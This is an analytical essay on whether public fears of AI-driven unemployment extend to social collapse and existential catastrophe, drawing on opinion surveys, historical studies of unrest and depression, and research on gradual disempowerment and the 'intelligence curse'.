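Respondents also had only three spaces to fill, and economic collapse could be fourth or fifth on many people's lists, behind climate change, war and disease. The word "extinction" may also have kept some people from naming economic collapse, even if they would agree that a depression could "threaten human survival".

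Even so, when researchers ask open questions about AI, between 7% and 29% of people bring up jobs or the economy, depending on the study. Very few mention economic ruin when asked what could wipe out humanity. Most people seem to distinguish economic harm from extinction when they have to name the causes themselves.

A more direct test would be to ask the people who name AI how they think it would cause extinction. In the Observatory's latest survey, about 100 people would have been asked. If ten of them described economic collapse, the plausible range for the true share would be about 4% to 16%, which is wide but would rule out most of them having unemployment in mind.

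It wouldn't cover the people who express concern about extinction only when a pollster brings it up. They appear to be a larger group, since 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, about twice the share who named AI in the Observatory's latest survey. The samples and questions differ too much to use the gap as an estimate. But if blending is common anywhere, it is more likely among people who had not thought about AI and extinction until someone asked.

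## How do people get from lost jobs to disaster?

Someone who names war as the most likely cause of extinction may have a longer story in mind, one that starts with AI replacing workers. In that story, new jobs don't appear, so incomes and tax revenue fall. The state fails to make up the loss, and poverty spreads. Unrest follows, and eventually courts, police and elected governments stop working. Hardly anyone sets out all of these steps. Each step depends on its own assumption, and some assumptions are much easier to accept than others.

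### What each link assumes

For AI to replace workers, it must be capable enough, and employers must also cut staff rather than get more out of the staff they have. An accounting firm whose employees become twice as productive could dismiss half of them or take on twice as many clients. Mass unemployment would require firms in many industries to choose dismissals or run out of new clients.

Lost jobs lead to disaster only if the people who lose them can't find other work. Earlier technologies destroyed many jobs but led to new ones over time, so anyone predicting disaster has to explain why AI would be different. AI might learn to do the new jobs too, or it might spread so fast through so many occupations that people can't retrain in time. If speed were the only problem, high unemployment would be temporary, though it could last a long time.

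Wages are only one kind of income, so a country's total income could rise even as people lost their jobs to AI. Companies would still sell their products, and their owners would receive money that used to go to employees. Tax revenue would fall if the government kept relying on taxes on wages, and in that case a rich country would be sharing its wealth badly. Tax revenue would also fall if unemployed people cut their spending so sharply that companies lost their customers and the whole economy shrank, which would be a very different disaster because the country would become poorer.

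People who expect lost jobs to lead to disaster must also assume that the government fails to prevent it. A rich country can afford to support its unemployed, so they must assume that politicians refuse to, perhaps because the owners of AI have too much influence. In a shrinking economy, they must assume that the government can't borrow enough or acts too late. *Work Quake*, a collection of essays by invited experts (Hutson, Downes and colleagues), includes most of this argument, but James Hutson thinks governments can prevent the outcome. Hutson, who heads AI research at Lindenwood University, considers widespread unemployment and economic contraction likely unless governments intervene with income support and retraining on the scale they did during the Covid pandemic. He describes regional downturns driven by weak demand for labour, falling consumption and social instability.

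People who lose their income fall into poverty only if their savings, help from relatives and any remaining benefits run out before they find another source of income. Poverty leads to unrest only if people blame someone and act together. They might instead move away, give up on politics or vote for another party.

Finally, the unrest has to be more than the police can contain or elected governments can respond to. If protests bring in a government that pays generous benefits, the chain ends there. Getting from social breakdown to extinction would take further steps.

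### Evidence that people reason this way

The most detailed evidence comes from Britain, where King's College London asked 2,000 people in April 2026 about several of the links between lost jobs and disaster. Over the next five years, 47% expected AI mainly to replace workers and 18% expected it mainly to assist them. While 28% agreed that AI would create enough new jobs and opportunities to make up for those lost, 48% disagreed. 59% thought companies would spend their savings from AI on more AI, "leading to further job losses", rather than on hiring.

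Most people (65%) also said the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% said society would share them fairly. About half (51%) agreed that AI would lead to more income inequality and a more polarised society. In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 Americans that King's cites for comparison, 55% agreed.

King's also asked about unrest, offering three predictions: AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, eliminate them too slowly to cause it, or create new jobs fast enough for society to adapt without major disruption. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

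| Group | Jobs lost, with unrest | Jobs lost, no unrest | Society adapts | Don't know | Share expecting unrest among those who expect lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 22% | 31% | 16% | 31% | 42% |
| Workers | 23% | 32% | 18% | 27% | 42% |
| People aged 16 to 29 | 28% | 34% | 18% | 20% | 45% |
| University students | 34% | 33% | 24% | 10% | 51% |
| Employers | 10% | 44% | 35% | 10% | 19% |

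Most members of the public who expected AI to eliminate jobs didn't expect unrest. Students were evenly split. Employers mostly expected job losses without unrest, perhaps because they can see how slowly their own organisations are changing.

The wording makes these figures hard to interpret. It links unrest to the speed of job losses, so no answer fitted people who expected slow but permanent losses to lead to riots. It also doesn't define "civil unrest", which could mean anything from a few nights of rioting to something close to civil war.

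Political chaos was the top worry in the August 2025 poll for Reuters, but the question was about people using AI to stir it up, so the result isn't evidence that people expect unrest over lost jobs. OODA Loop, a site that publishes technology briefs, connects the worry to realistic AI videos of events that never happened.

American polls show doubts about whether the government will help. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides based on surveys of online panels, reports that 79% of respondents were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. It also reports that 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could replace them, and 72% that it would drive down wages for people like them. The firm uses the phrase "tinderbox economy" in the slides, but none of the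 questions shown is about unrest.

When Blue Rose asked what the government should prioritise, 54% chose creating good jobs for workers who lose theirs to AI, 17% chose direct payments and 15% wanted no intervention. People who chose job creation presumably think it could work, which suggests that many see the later steps from job loss to disaster as avoidable.

When asked an open question, some people describe several steps on the way from lost jobs to disaster. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,741 American voters, which included an open question about how AI would change things over the next five years. Roughly one in five of those who answered raised job loss or the concentration of wealth, making this the most common theme. Job loss was not the most common theme when Pew asked an open question about AI's risks.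 The difference may be because Change Research asked about changes rather than dangers and counted wealth together with jobs. One woman expected "massive layoffs", then "huge unemployment", and then growing wealth at the top "while the bottom half sinks lower". None of the published answers goes on to unrest or collapse, though the firm published only a small selection.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, come closest to finding the whole chain from lost jobs to disaster. They asked 330 Americans to write down their fears and hopes about AI, recruiting them through Prolific to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Reduced employment opportunities was the largest theme, with 144 mentions. They summarize the fear as companies might prefer AI because it costs less than employees, and this could set off a chain reaction leading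 to more poverty, social unrest and a worse quality of life for many.

That sentence is strong evidence that some form of the idea was present, but the researchers don't say how many participants wrote the whole sequence. The one participant they quote there mentions only that companies wouldn't have to provide benefits such as health insurance or time off. Answers were also limited to 350 characters, or about 60 words, which left little room for a seven-step argument.

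No published study appears to have asked the same people about every step from lost jobs to disaster. King's asked one sample about several steps but reports the answers to each question separately. Surveys provide good evidence of what people believe about the early steps. Many people expect AI to replace workers, expect too few new jobs and think the gains will go to the rich. Blue Rose measured concern that the state will fail to compensate people, but not whether respondents expect that failure. The evidence that people expect unrest comes largely from the one King's question, and none of these surveys includes a question on whether AI will cause widespread poverty or the breakdown of institutions.

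In the King's totals, 57% of the public expected widespread unemployment and 22% expected unrest, so at least 35% expected the unemployment without choosing the unrest. Leaving aside people who answered "don't know", no more than 22% could have expected lost jobs to lead to unrest. The share who also expected that unrest to break down institutions must be smaller, unless everyone in that group expected it.

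### The versions people may be repeating

Well-known people have published parts of the argument that lost jobs lead to disaster, so others can pick it up from them. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. The top of that range is not far below the Depression peak of 25.6%.

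But Amodei was describing a rich country. In one scenario he considered very possible, cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced and 20% of people have no job. Such a government could afford to compensate them, and he suggested a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. He worried about inequality, and that ordinary people would lose their leverage in a democracy if they no longer created economic value, but in the interview he didn't predict riots or collapse.

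*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei has since changed his account of AI and white-collar jobs. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

Talk of a "permanent underclass" is mainly about what follows the layoffs. In this scenario, the owners of AI take the gains, and everyone else has no labour worth selling and so no way back up. Wilkins, in *Ordinary People Fear AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, describes unemployed people left with nothing while a tiny handful get everything, though he adds that there is little evidence yet that AI can do this to the world's workers. This version is bleaker than Amodei's because it never ends, but it stops at inequality. It is almost the opposite of social collapse,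 because the underclass can be permanent only if unrest doesn't overturn the system.

Two essays from February 2026 reached very large audiences. In one, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, compared the moment to February 2020, when the pandemic was approaching and most Americans were unprepared. Fortune (2026) reports that his essay drew 85 million views on X. He warned mainly about jobs, telling white-collar workers that what had already happened in his own field would soon happen in theirs.

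Later that month Citrini Research, which publishes a popular finance newsletter, described more steps in the chain. Its essay with Alap Shah, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is an imaginary memo from June 2028. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a critical response by Linas, summarises the steps. Companies replace white-collar workers with AI agents, and those workers stop spending. Businesses that depend on consumers suffer, and borrowers default on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. The losses spread to insurers, and the stock market falls.

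By the date of the memo, American share prices have fallen 38%, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the economy is stuck in a deflationary spiral, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike Amodei's country, this one becomes poorer. Yet its unemployment rate is only about what the United States had in late 1930, early in the Depression, and the main disaster is a financial crisis in which society does not collapse. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". Investors seem to have taken it seriously anyway. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this "self-published work of fiction" had helped push share prices down that week, perhaps the first such work to do so. The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal based on current economic data.

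Political ads can get from lost jobs to disaster in far fewer steps. Blue Rose, a firm that tests how much videos raise support for Democrats, includes a sample script in its slides. In the script, AI is on course to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and the result will be "mass unemployment, foreclosures, and chaos" if corporations get their way. The script then offers guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. The firm found that populist messages about AI raised support more than messages on other topics, so campaigns have a reason to repeat them.

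It is hard to tell how much of public opinion comes from these accounts. In the King's survey, 56% thought it at least fairly likely that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25% said the same of a more hopeful World Economic Forum forecast, in which AI displaces about 90 million jobs worldwide but creates nearly twice as many. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Bobby Duffy, who directs the university's Policy Institute, said the public's fear was perhaps no surprise given predictions like Amodei's.

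An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that forecasts make people worry about their jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey from March 2024. Randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation were "stubborn". But reading one short passage is different from hearing the same forecast for a year, and AI has improved a lot since 2024. People may also have drawn their own conclusions from using it.

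None of these accounts describes unemployment leading to human extinction. Anyone who believes it would has added the last steps of the argument themselves or found them elsewhere.

### Multiplying the links

A person can be nearly certain that AI will take many jobs and still think collapse unlikely. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first has happened:

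P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

With seven links, the same step repeats until the end of the chain. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, not to estimate the real risks.

| Link | Probability, given all the earlier links | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a large share of workers | 95% | 95% |
| Too few new jobs appear | 60% | 57% |
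| Incomes and tax revenue fall | 70% | 40% |
| The state fails to compensate | 50% | 20% |
| Poverty spreads | 80% | 16% |
| Serious unrest follows | 50% | 8% |
| Institutions break down | 20% | 1.6% |

This imaginary person thinks only the last link is unlikely and gives every other link at least a 50% chance, but the chance of collapse is still below 2%. Higher confidence would raise the result a lot, though perhaps less than one might expect. Someone who kept the 95% and gave each of the other six links 90% would get about 50%.

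A vivid story makes this arithmetic easy to miss. The Citrini memo describes 2028 as the past, so readers encounter each event as something that has already happened and don't have to ask how likely it was. The details also make the story feel more plausible, even though each one is another way for it to be wrong. Psychologists call the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a specific combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Linas objects that Citrini's scenario needs the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has while every force that would normally counteract a crisis fails, a combination less likely than either condition alone.

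The Blue Rose figures may show something similar. In the next year, 52% were concerned about themselves or a family member losing a job, while 56% were concerned about this happening because of AI. Losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason. Concern isn't the same as a probability estimate, and the order of the questions may explain part of the four-point gap. Still, naming AI as the cause seems to have made job loss more worrying, even though it covers fewer cases.

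Multiplying the probabilities can also make the answer too low if people don't estimate each one as though every earlier step had already happened. A person might give institutional breakdown a 1% chance in the country as it is today, but a 20% chance after years of unemployment, poverty and riots. Using the 1% in the last row would cut the answer from 1.6% to 0.08%. Splitting the chain into more steps also lowers the answer if people don't raise their estimates for each smaller step.

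Job loss could also lead to collapse in other ways. A financial crisis like the one Citrini describes could bankrupt a government that was trying hard to help, and unrest could begin among people who fear poverty before they experience it. The 1.6% covers only the sequence above, so the same person's total estimate for a collapse caused by AI unemployment should be somewhat higher.

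## Does mass unemployment lead to unrest and collapse?

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. American unemployment was still low in March 2026, and Armin Granulo, who studies attitudes to AI at LMU Munich, considers AI's effect on the labour market limited so far, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. A low national rate can hide job losses in particular occupations, but it rules out unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression.

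Evidence on the effects of mass unemployment comes from older shocks, such as new farm machines, budget cuts, banking crises and the closure of a village's only factory. Each provides evidence on only part of the sequence from unemployment to unrest to collapse.

### Machines and riots

The best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause unrest comes from rural England. In the early 19th century, farm workers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. Threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one the work of ten. In August 1830, workers in Kent began the Swing riots. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

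In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and agricultural surveys, then compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and local conditions may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on such soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with none of it. Before 1830, soil type made no clear difference to unrest, which suggests the machines explain the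 later gap.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparison, each extra machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots, but the method based on soil puts the figure at more than six. Poor records of the machines probably explain part of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one.

The riots didn't require mass unemployment. In 1834, winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread. But many people who still had work had lost winter earnings, the harvest had been poor, and news had come of revolutions in France and Belgium. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compares the riots to a wildfire and says the question is why the forest was dry, since somebody will always throw a match.

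Access to other jobs seems to have greatly weakened the link between machines and riots. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link was only a third as strong, probably because workers could move to the towns. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive. If AI replaced workers in most occupations at once, they might have no similar source of other jobs.

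The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The state survived, and Caprettini and Voth cite research linking the riots to political reform soon afterwards. An earlier version of their paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. Unrest over AI might similarly slow the job losses that caused it, and so prevent collapse.

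### Budget cuts and banking crises

In the unemployment chain, falling tax revenue leads the state to abandon people who have lost their jobs. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* provides the most relevant evidence on this step. It uses *New York Times* reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008.

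When government spending was rising, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents of unrest a year. Moderate spending cuts made no difference. Countries averaged 2.7 incidents a year when cuts were more than 3% of GDP, and about four when they were 5% or more. Tax rises had little effect.

A slump could cause both budget cuts and unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth also predicted each country's cuts from its neighbours' earlier budget decisions. Larger cuts still led to more unrest. The link also held after 1970, when they had better data and could account for changes in unemployment.

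Spending cuts mattered more than the depth of the slump. For a country of ten million people whose economy is shrinking by 2% a year and whose government is cutting spending by 1% of GDP, the model predicts about 0.1 incidents a year. If the economy shrinks by 10% instead, the prediction rises to about 0.3, but if the government cuts spending by 10% of GDP, it rises to 0.7. Much of the danger from AI unemployment may therefore depend on what governments do. In Amodei's scenario the economy grows fast, so a government would have no financial reason to make such cuts.

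Most of the extra incidents were strikes, demonstrations and riots, not attempts to seize power. States can also survive far more unrest than the average austerity programme provokes. Italy had 38 incidents in 1947, the most of any country in any year, but its new republic survived. Germany had five attempts to overthrow the government in 1923, but its democracy lasted another decade.

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examines politics after banking crises, using results from 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, though its data on far-right parties begin in 1919. In the five years after a crisis, the far-right vote share rose by about 30%, so a party with 10% would typically rise to 13%. Far-left parties made no comparable gains. Street protests more than doubled, from about 1.2 to just under three a year. In crises after the Second World War,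 governing parties also lost around four percentage points of the vote. Nearly all the political effects had faded ten years after the crisis.

Ordinary recessions had little or no effect of this kind. Funke and colleagues also examined slumps without a banking crisis that were at least as deep as the average financial recession, and found much weaker effects. This weakens the argument that mass unemployment leads to unrest and collapse, because a deep slump puts many people out of work whether or not banks fail. Perhaps voters are angrier when they can blame bankers and the politicians who rescued them. If so, Citrini's imagined crisis, with its defaults and failing lenders, would be more dangerous politically than equally large job losses in a stable financial system.

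However, we can't learn much from either study about permanent mass unemployment. People who lost their jobs in these slumps could usually hope that an economic recovery would bring new ones. If people lost that hope because of AI, the political effects might last much longer than ten years.

### Resignation in Marienthal, dictatorship in Germany

Some unemployed people withdraw from politics instead of rebelling. Marienthal, an Austrian village of 1,486 people, had grown up around a textile factory that shut down in stages between July 1929 and early 1930. Unemployment affected about three-quarters of the village's families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Otto Bauer, the leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary, according to Marcus's history of the period.

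*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) draws on life histories, records of meals, and visits to political meetings and about a hundred homes. Incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages. It describes the most common attitude as resignation. Families looked after their homes and children but had stopped making plans or expecting anything to change.

Political activity fell sharply. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members, although it had cut fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. Subscriptions to its main newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, despite a reduced rate. Its share of the vote hardly changed, from 80% in 1929 to 79% in 1932. Before the closure, party meetings had often ended in fist fights. During the heated provincial campaign of 1932, the only trouble in Marienthal was a few destroyed posters.

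People were still angry, but some directed their anger at their neighbours. Anonymous reports of villagers working while drawing unemployment relief rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 were unfounded. One man had written 130 job applications in his first year without work and received no replies. He told the researchers he hoped everything would collapse, but he spent half the day in bed and rarely left the house.

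Evidence from one village can't answer Bauer's question, especially when a single party won four-fifths of the vote there. Jahoda and colleagues noted that the village's calm contrasted with events in Germany at the time, and suggested that people in Marienthal may have felt united because they were all in the same position. AI might cause more resentment, since some people would become very rich while others lost their jobs.

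Resignation doesn't necessarily protect a democracy either. People who have given up on politics may be less likely to riot, but also less likely to defend their parliament. Austria's chancellor shut down the national parliament in March 1933.

Germany is the strongest precedent for political breakdown. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 18.3% in 1930 to more than 30% in both elections of 1932 and over 40% in March 1933, according to Funke and colleagues. American unemployment peaked that same spring, yet the United States remained a democracy. Far-right parties also did better during the 1930s in Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, but didn't win control of the government. Mass unemployment probably helped the Nazis, but it didn't produce the same outcome everywhere.

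The German state did not collapse either. Its police, army and tax offices kept working, now for a dictatorship. The disaster in Germany was a state that became far too powerful, rather than the lawlessness people might expect from mass unemployment.

### Lost trust, backlash and violence

People may lose faith in democracy before AI takes their jobs. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers accounted for politics, attitudes to technology and social background.

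To test whether believing that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates reduces trust in democracy, researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about such a future, and others read about the reverse. Those who read the pessimistic version reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved politically in AI's future development. ScienceBlog reports that the effect was very large.

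The comparison was with an optimistic future, so good news raising trust could explain part of the difference. The published summary also doesn't show that the effect lasts. Still, the lower willingness to get involved looks more like the withdrawal in Marienthal than the riots in Kent.

Other people may turn to politicians who promise to protect them. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that 37.5% of respondents expected AI to cause a range of economic harms, including lower employment and wages. This group favoured taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration. Another 33.5% expected AI to complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers in at least some ways. Politicians could build a populist movement on the first group's fears, but voting for such a movement is not unrest. Taxes or regulation might also reduce the harm.

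Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, thinks a few people will turn to violence. He told The National (2026) that the prospect of mass job losses, together with the way technology executives talk, leaves some people feeling they have no other recourse.

In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), Veilleux-Lepage argues that people become more likely to turn violent when they believe they have been harmed and can't get redress by legitimate means. AI could encourage that belief because it spreads faster than governments can change labour laws, benefits and training, and because it can be hard to tell who is responsible when software replaces a worker. He expects some of the resulting anger to fall on visible targets, such as AI executives, data centres and the local politicians who approve them.

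He doesn't claim that lost jobs are enough to cause violence, and he makes no forecast. Of the hundreds of millions of people with worries of this kind, fewer than a handful have allegedly carried out attacks. His two opening examples, both from April 2026, have little to do with unemployment. In San Francisco, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Investigators found writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots into a councillor's home and left a note opposing data centres. So far, there is very little evidence that AI job losses cause political violence.

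### Welfare, policing and speed

Welfare can keep mass unemployment from leading to unrest or collapse by replacing lost income, but having a welfare system isn't enough. England had one in 1830, though it was already under strain. In Marienthal, relief kept most unemployed families fed, though badly, and a few lost even that. Ponticelli and Voth's results suggest that withdrawing support people already have is particularly risky for governments. In France in 1995, most protests against a large austerity plan came right after the prime minister presented it to parliament, before many people could have felt its effects.

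Money may not replace everything people lose with a job. Veilleux-Lepage cites research by Gidron and Hall, who found that a perceived fall in social standing predicted support for the radical right better than people's material position did. A government could pay unemployed workers generously and still face a backlash from people who felt useless. This may partly explain why far more people in the Blue Rose survey wanted the government to create good jobs than to send direct payments.

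Police or soldiers can contain unrest without removing its cause, as the army did in 1830. Ponticelli and Voth found that budget cuts led to unrest in democracies, but the link was weak in more autocratic countries, where the authorities are more likely to repress protests. A government facing millions of unemployed people could therefore keep order by becoming less democratic. This would prevent mass unemployment from leading to lawlessness, but citizens might still regard the result as a catastrophe.

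The speed of job losses matters because people need time to find other work and governments need time to help them. Caprettini and Voth contrast threshing machines with the later technologies that replaced telephone operators and secretaries. Those technologies affected a small part of the workforce and spread relatively gradually, while threshing machines took the main winter income from the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no new skilled jobs. AI could resemble either case. If it eliminated a tenth of jobs over 30 years, many of the losses could come through retirement, but the same losses in three years would leave millions of people looking for work at once.

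### How strong is each link?

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI replaces a large share of workers | It hasn't happened yet. Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, not most kinds at once. |
| Too few new jobs appear | This has happened in places like Marienthal and during national slumps. Permanent mass unemployment across a rich country would be new. |
| Incomes and tax revenue fall | Deep slumps have this effect, but an economy growing because of AI might not. |
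| The state fails to compensate | This depends mainly on policy, especially in a growing economy. |
| Poverty spreads | Marienthal provides strong evidence that it does when relief is far below wages. |
| Serious unrest follows | Job losses and large budget cuts can both raise the risk, but many unemployed people withdraw from politics instead. |
| Institutions break down | Germany is a precedent for the loss of democracy. None of these studies describes a rich country whose state collapsed because of unemployment. |

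The later links are therefore weaker than the earlier ones, except for the first two, which would require AI to do something no earlier technology has done. If it did, history would be a less reliable guide to what followed, because past governments had to support the unemployed only until jobs returned, and this time they might have to do so indefinitely.

Even the complete collapse of one country would be far from a global catastrophe unless its crisis spread or many other countries failed at about the same time. AI makes simultaneous job losses more plausible, since companies around the world can buy the same systems. But countries differ in their welfare systems, public finances and politics, so they are unlikely to handle those losses equally badly.

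War is probably the more dangerous way for a national crisis to spread. The Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, and they started a war that killed roughly 3% of the world's population. That was an immense disaster, but well short of the forecasting tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe. A nuclear war could kill far more people, though it would take much more than unemployment to start one.

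## Can economic displacement end in an existential catastrophe?

Some researchers argue that if AI replaced human work, people could permanently lose control over their own future. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so someone who answers a question about human survival with unemployment in mind hasn't necessarily misread it. Past depressions were different because they ended, and even the one that helped bring the Nazis to power didn't destroy humanity's prospects.

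An argument that economic displacement could end in an existential catastrophe has to explain why the damage would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a financial collapse, or even an unprecedented global disaster, doesn't imply extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances and some would adapt. A disaster that people survive isn't existential if they can rebuild a civilisation and still have a say in its future. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing its influence over the long-term future, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

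### How people could lose power along with their work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that economic displacement could end in an existential catastrophe. They assume that governments, economies and other large institutions serve people fairly well today but are not guaranteed to keep doing so. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions this assumption. If institutions already respond badly to people, people have less to lose to AI, but also weaker means of correcting what goes wrong.

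Kulveit and colleagues then explain why institutions serve people. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people's labour. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey. Courts and ministries need officials to write and apply the law, and those officials can object. The influence people have through their labour is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

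The next premise is that AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages, replace police and soldiers with machines, and let AI write laws too complicated for citizens to follow. People without wages would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want. People could still vote but might struggle to judge decisions they couldn't understand.

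Institutions also reward some behaviour that harms people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow those incentives more effectively than humans do. For example, a company that profits from keeping customers on their phones could use AI to get better at it. Problems in one institution also spread to others. For instance, the owners of AI can spend their wealth on political influence, and the resulting laws can make them richer.

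The final premise is that people would end up unable to control resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed and protect themselves. Nobody would have to plan this. Each company would replace its staff because its competitors had, and a government that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind its rivals. Reversing the change would be hard because people would have lost the tools they first used to win power, such as strikes, which achieve little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

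This last premise has the least support. An institution can stop needing people without abandoning them, much as families look after relatives who can't work. The earlier premises explain why people's position might become less secure, but showing that people would lose it requires a further argument.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their needs. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the share of income going to humans fell from 100% to 5%, people would be five times richer on average but control only a twentieth of the spending, so their disempowerment would be relative. If their share fell to 0.5%, they would have half as much as before, and AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy.

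### The intelligence curse

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a government funded by oil gains little from schools or a prosperous workforce. If governments and companies earned their money from AI, they would have the same reason to neglect people. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because an oil state still needs humans to run its army and ministries, and oil eventually runs out.

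But resource-rich states vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has done better still, with a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

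Drago and Laine reply that neither success is easy to copy. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Oman's rulers expanded welfare partly because they faced credible threats of revolt, but a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might have little to fear from a revolt.

The reply about Norway partly supports the other side. Many of the countries likely to adopt AI first are already democracies, and Drago and Laine themselves cite a study in which countries that were fairly democratic before they discovered oil avoided the political damage. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so Norway still depends heavily on its workers, and there is no example yet of a government that hardly needs its people.

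### Many smaller harms

Permanent damage might also come from a combination of harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the usual view as the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is dangerous.

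Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI does the new work too. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income. This is close to the start of the unemployment chain, but people in the scenario also live with convincing fake media, mass surveillance and easily hacked household devices. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then triggers blackouts, market crashes, riots and wars. Mass unemployment makes this world more fragile, but the attack could do enormous damage without it.

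Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ruining humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected. Covid, for example, disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how a crisis could reach every country at once, but not why none of them would recover, and most economies did recover from Covid.

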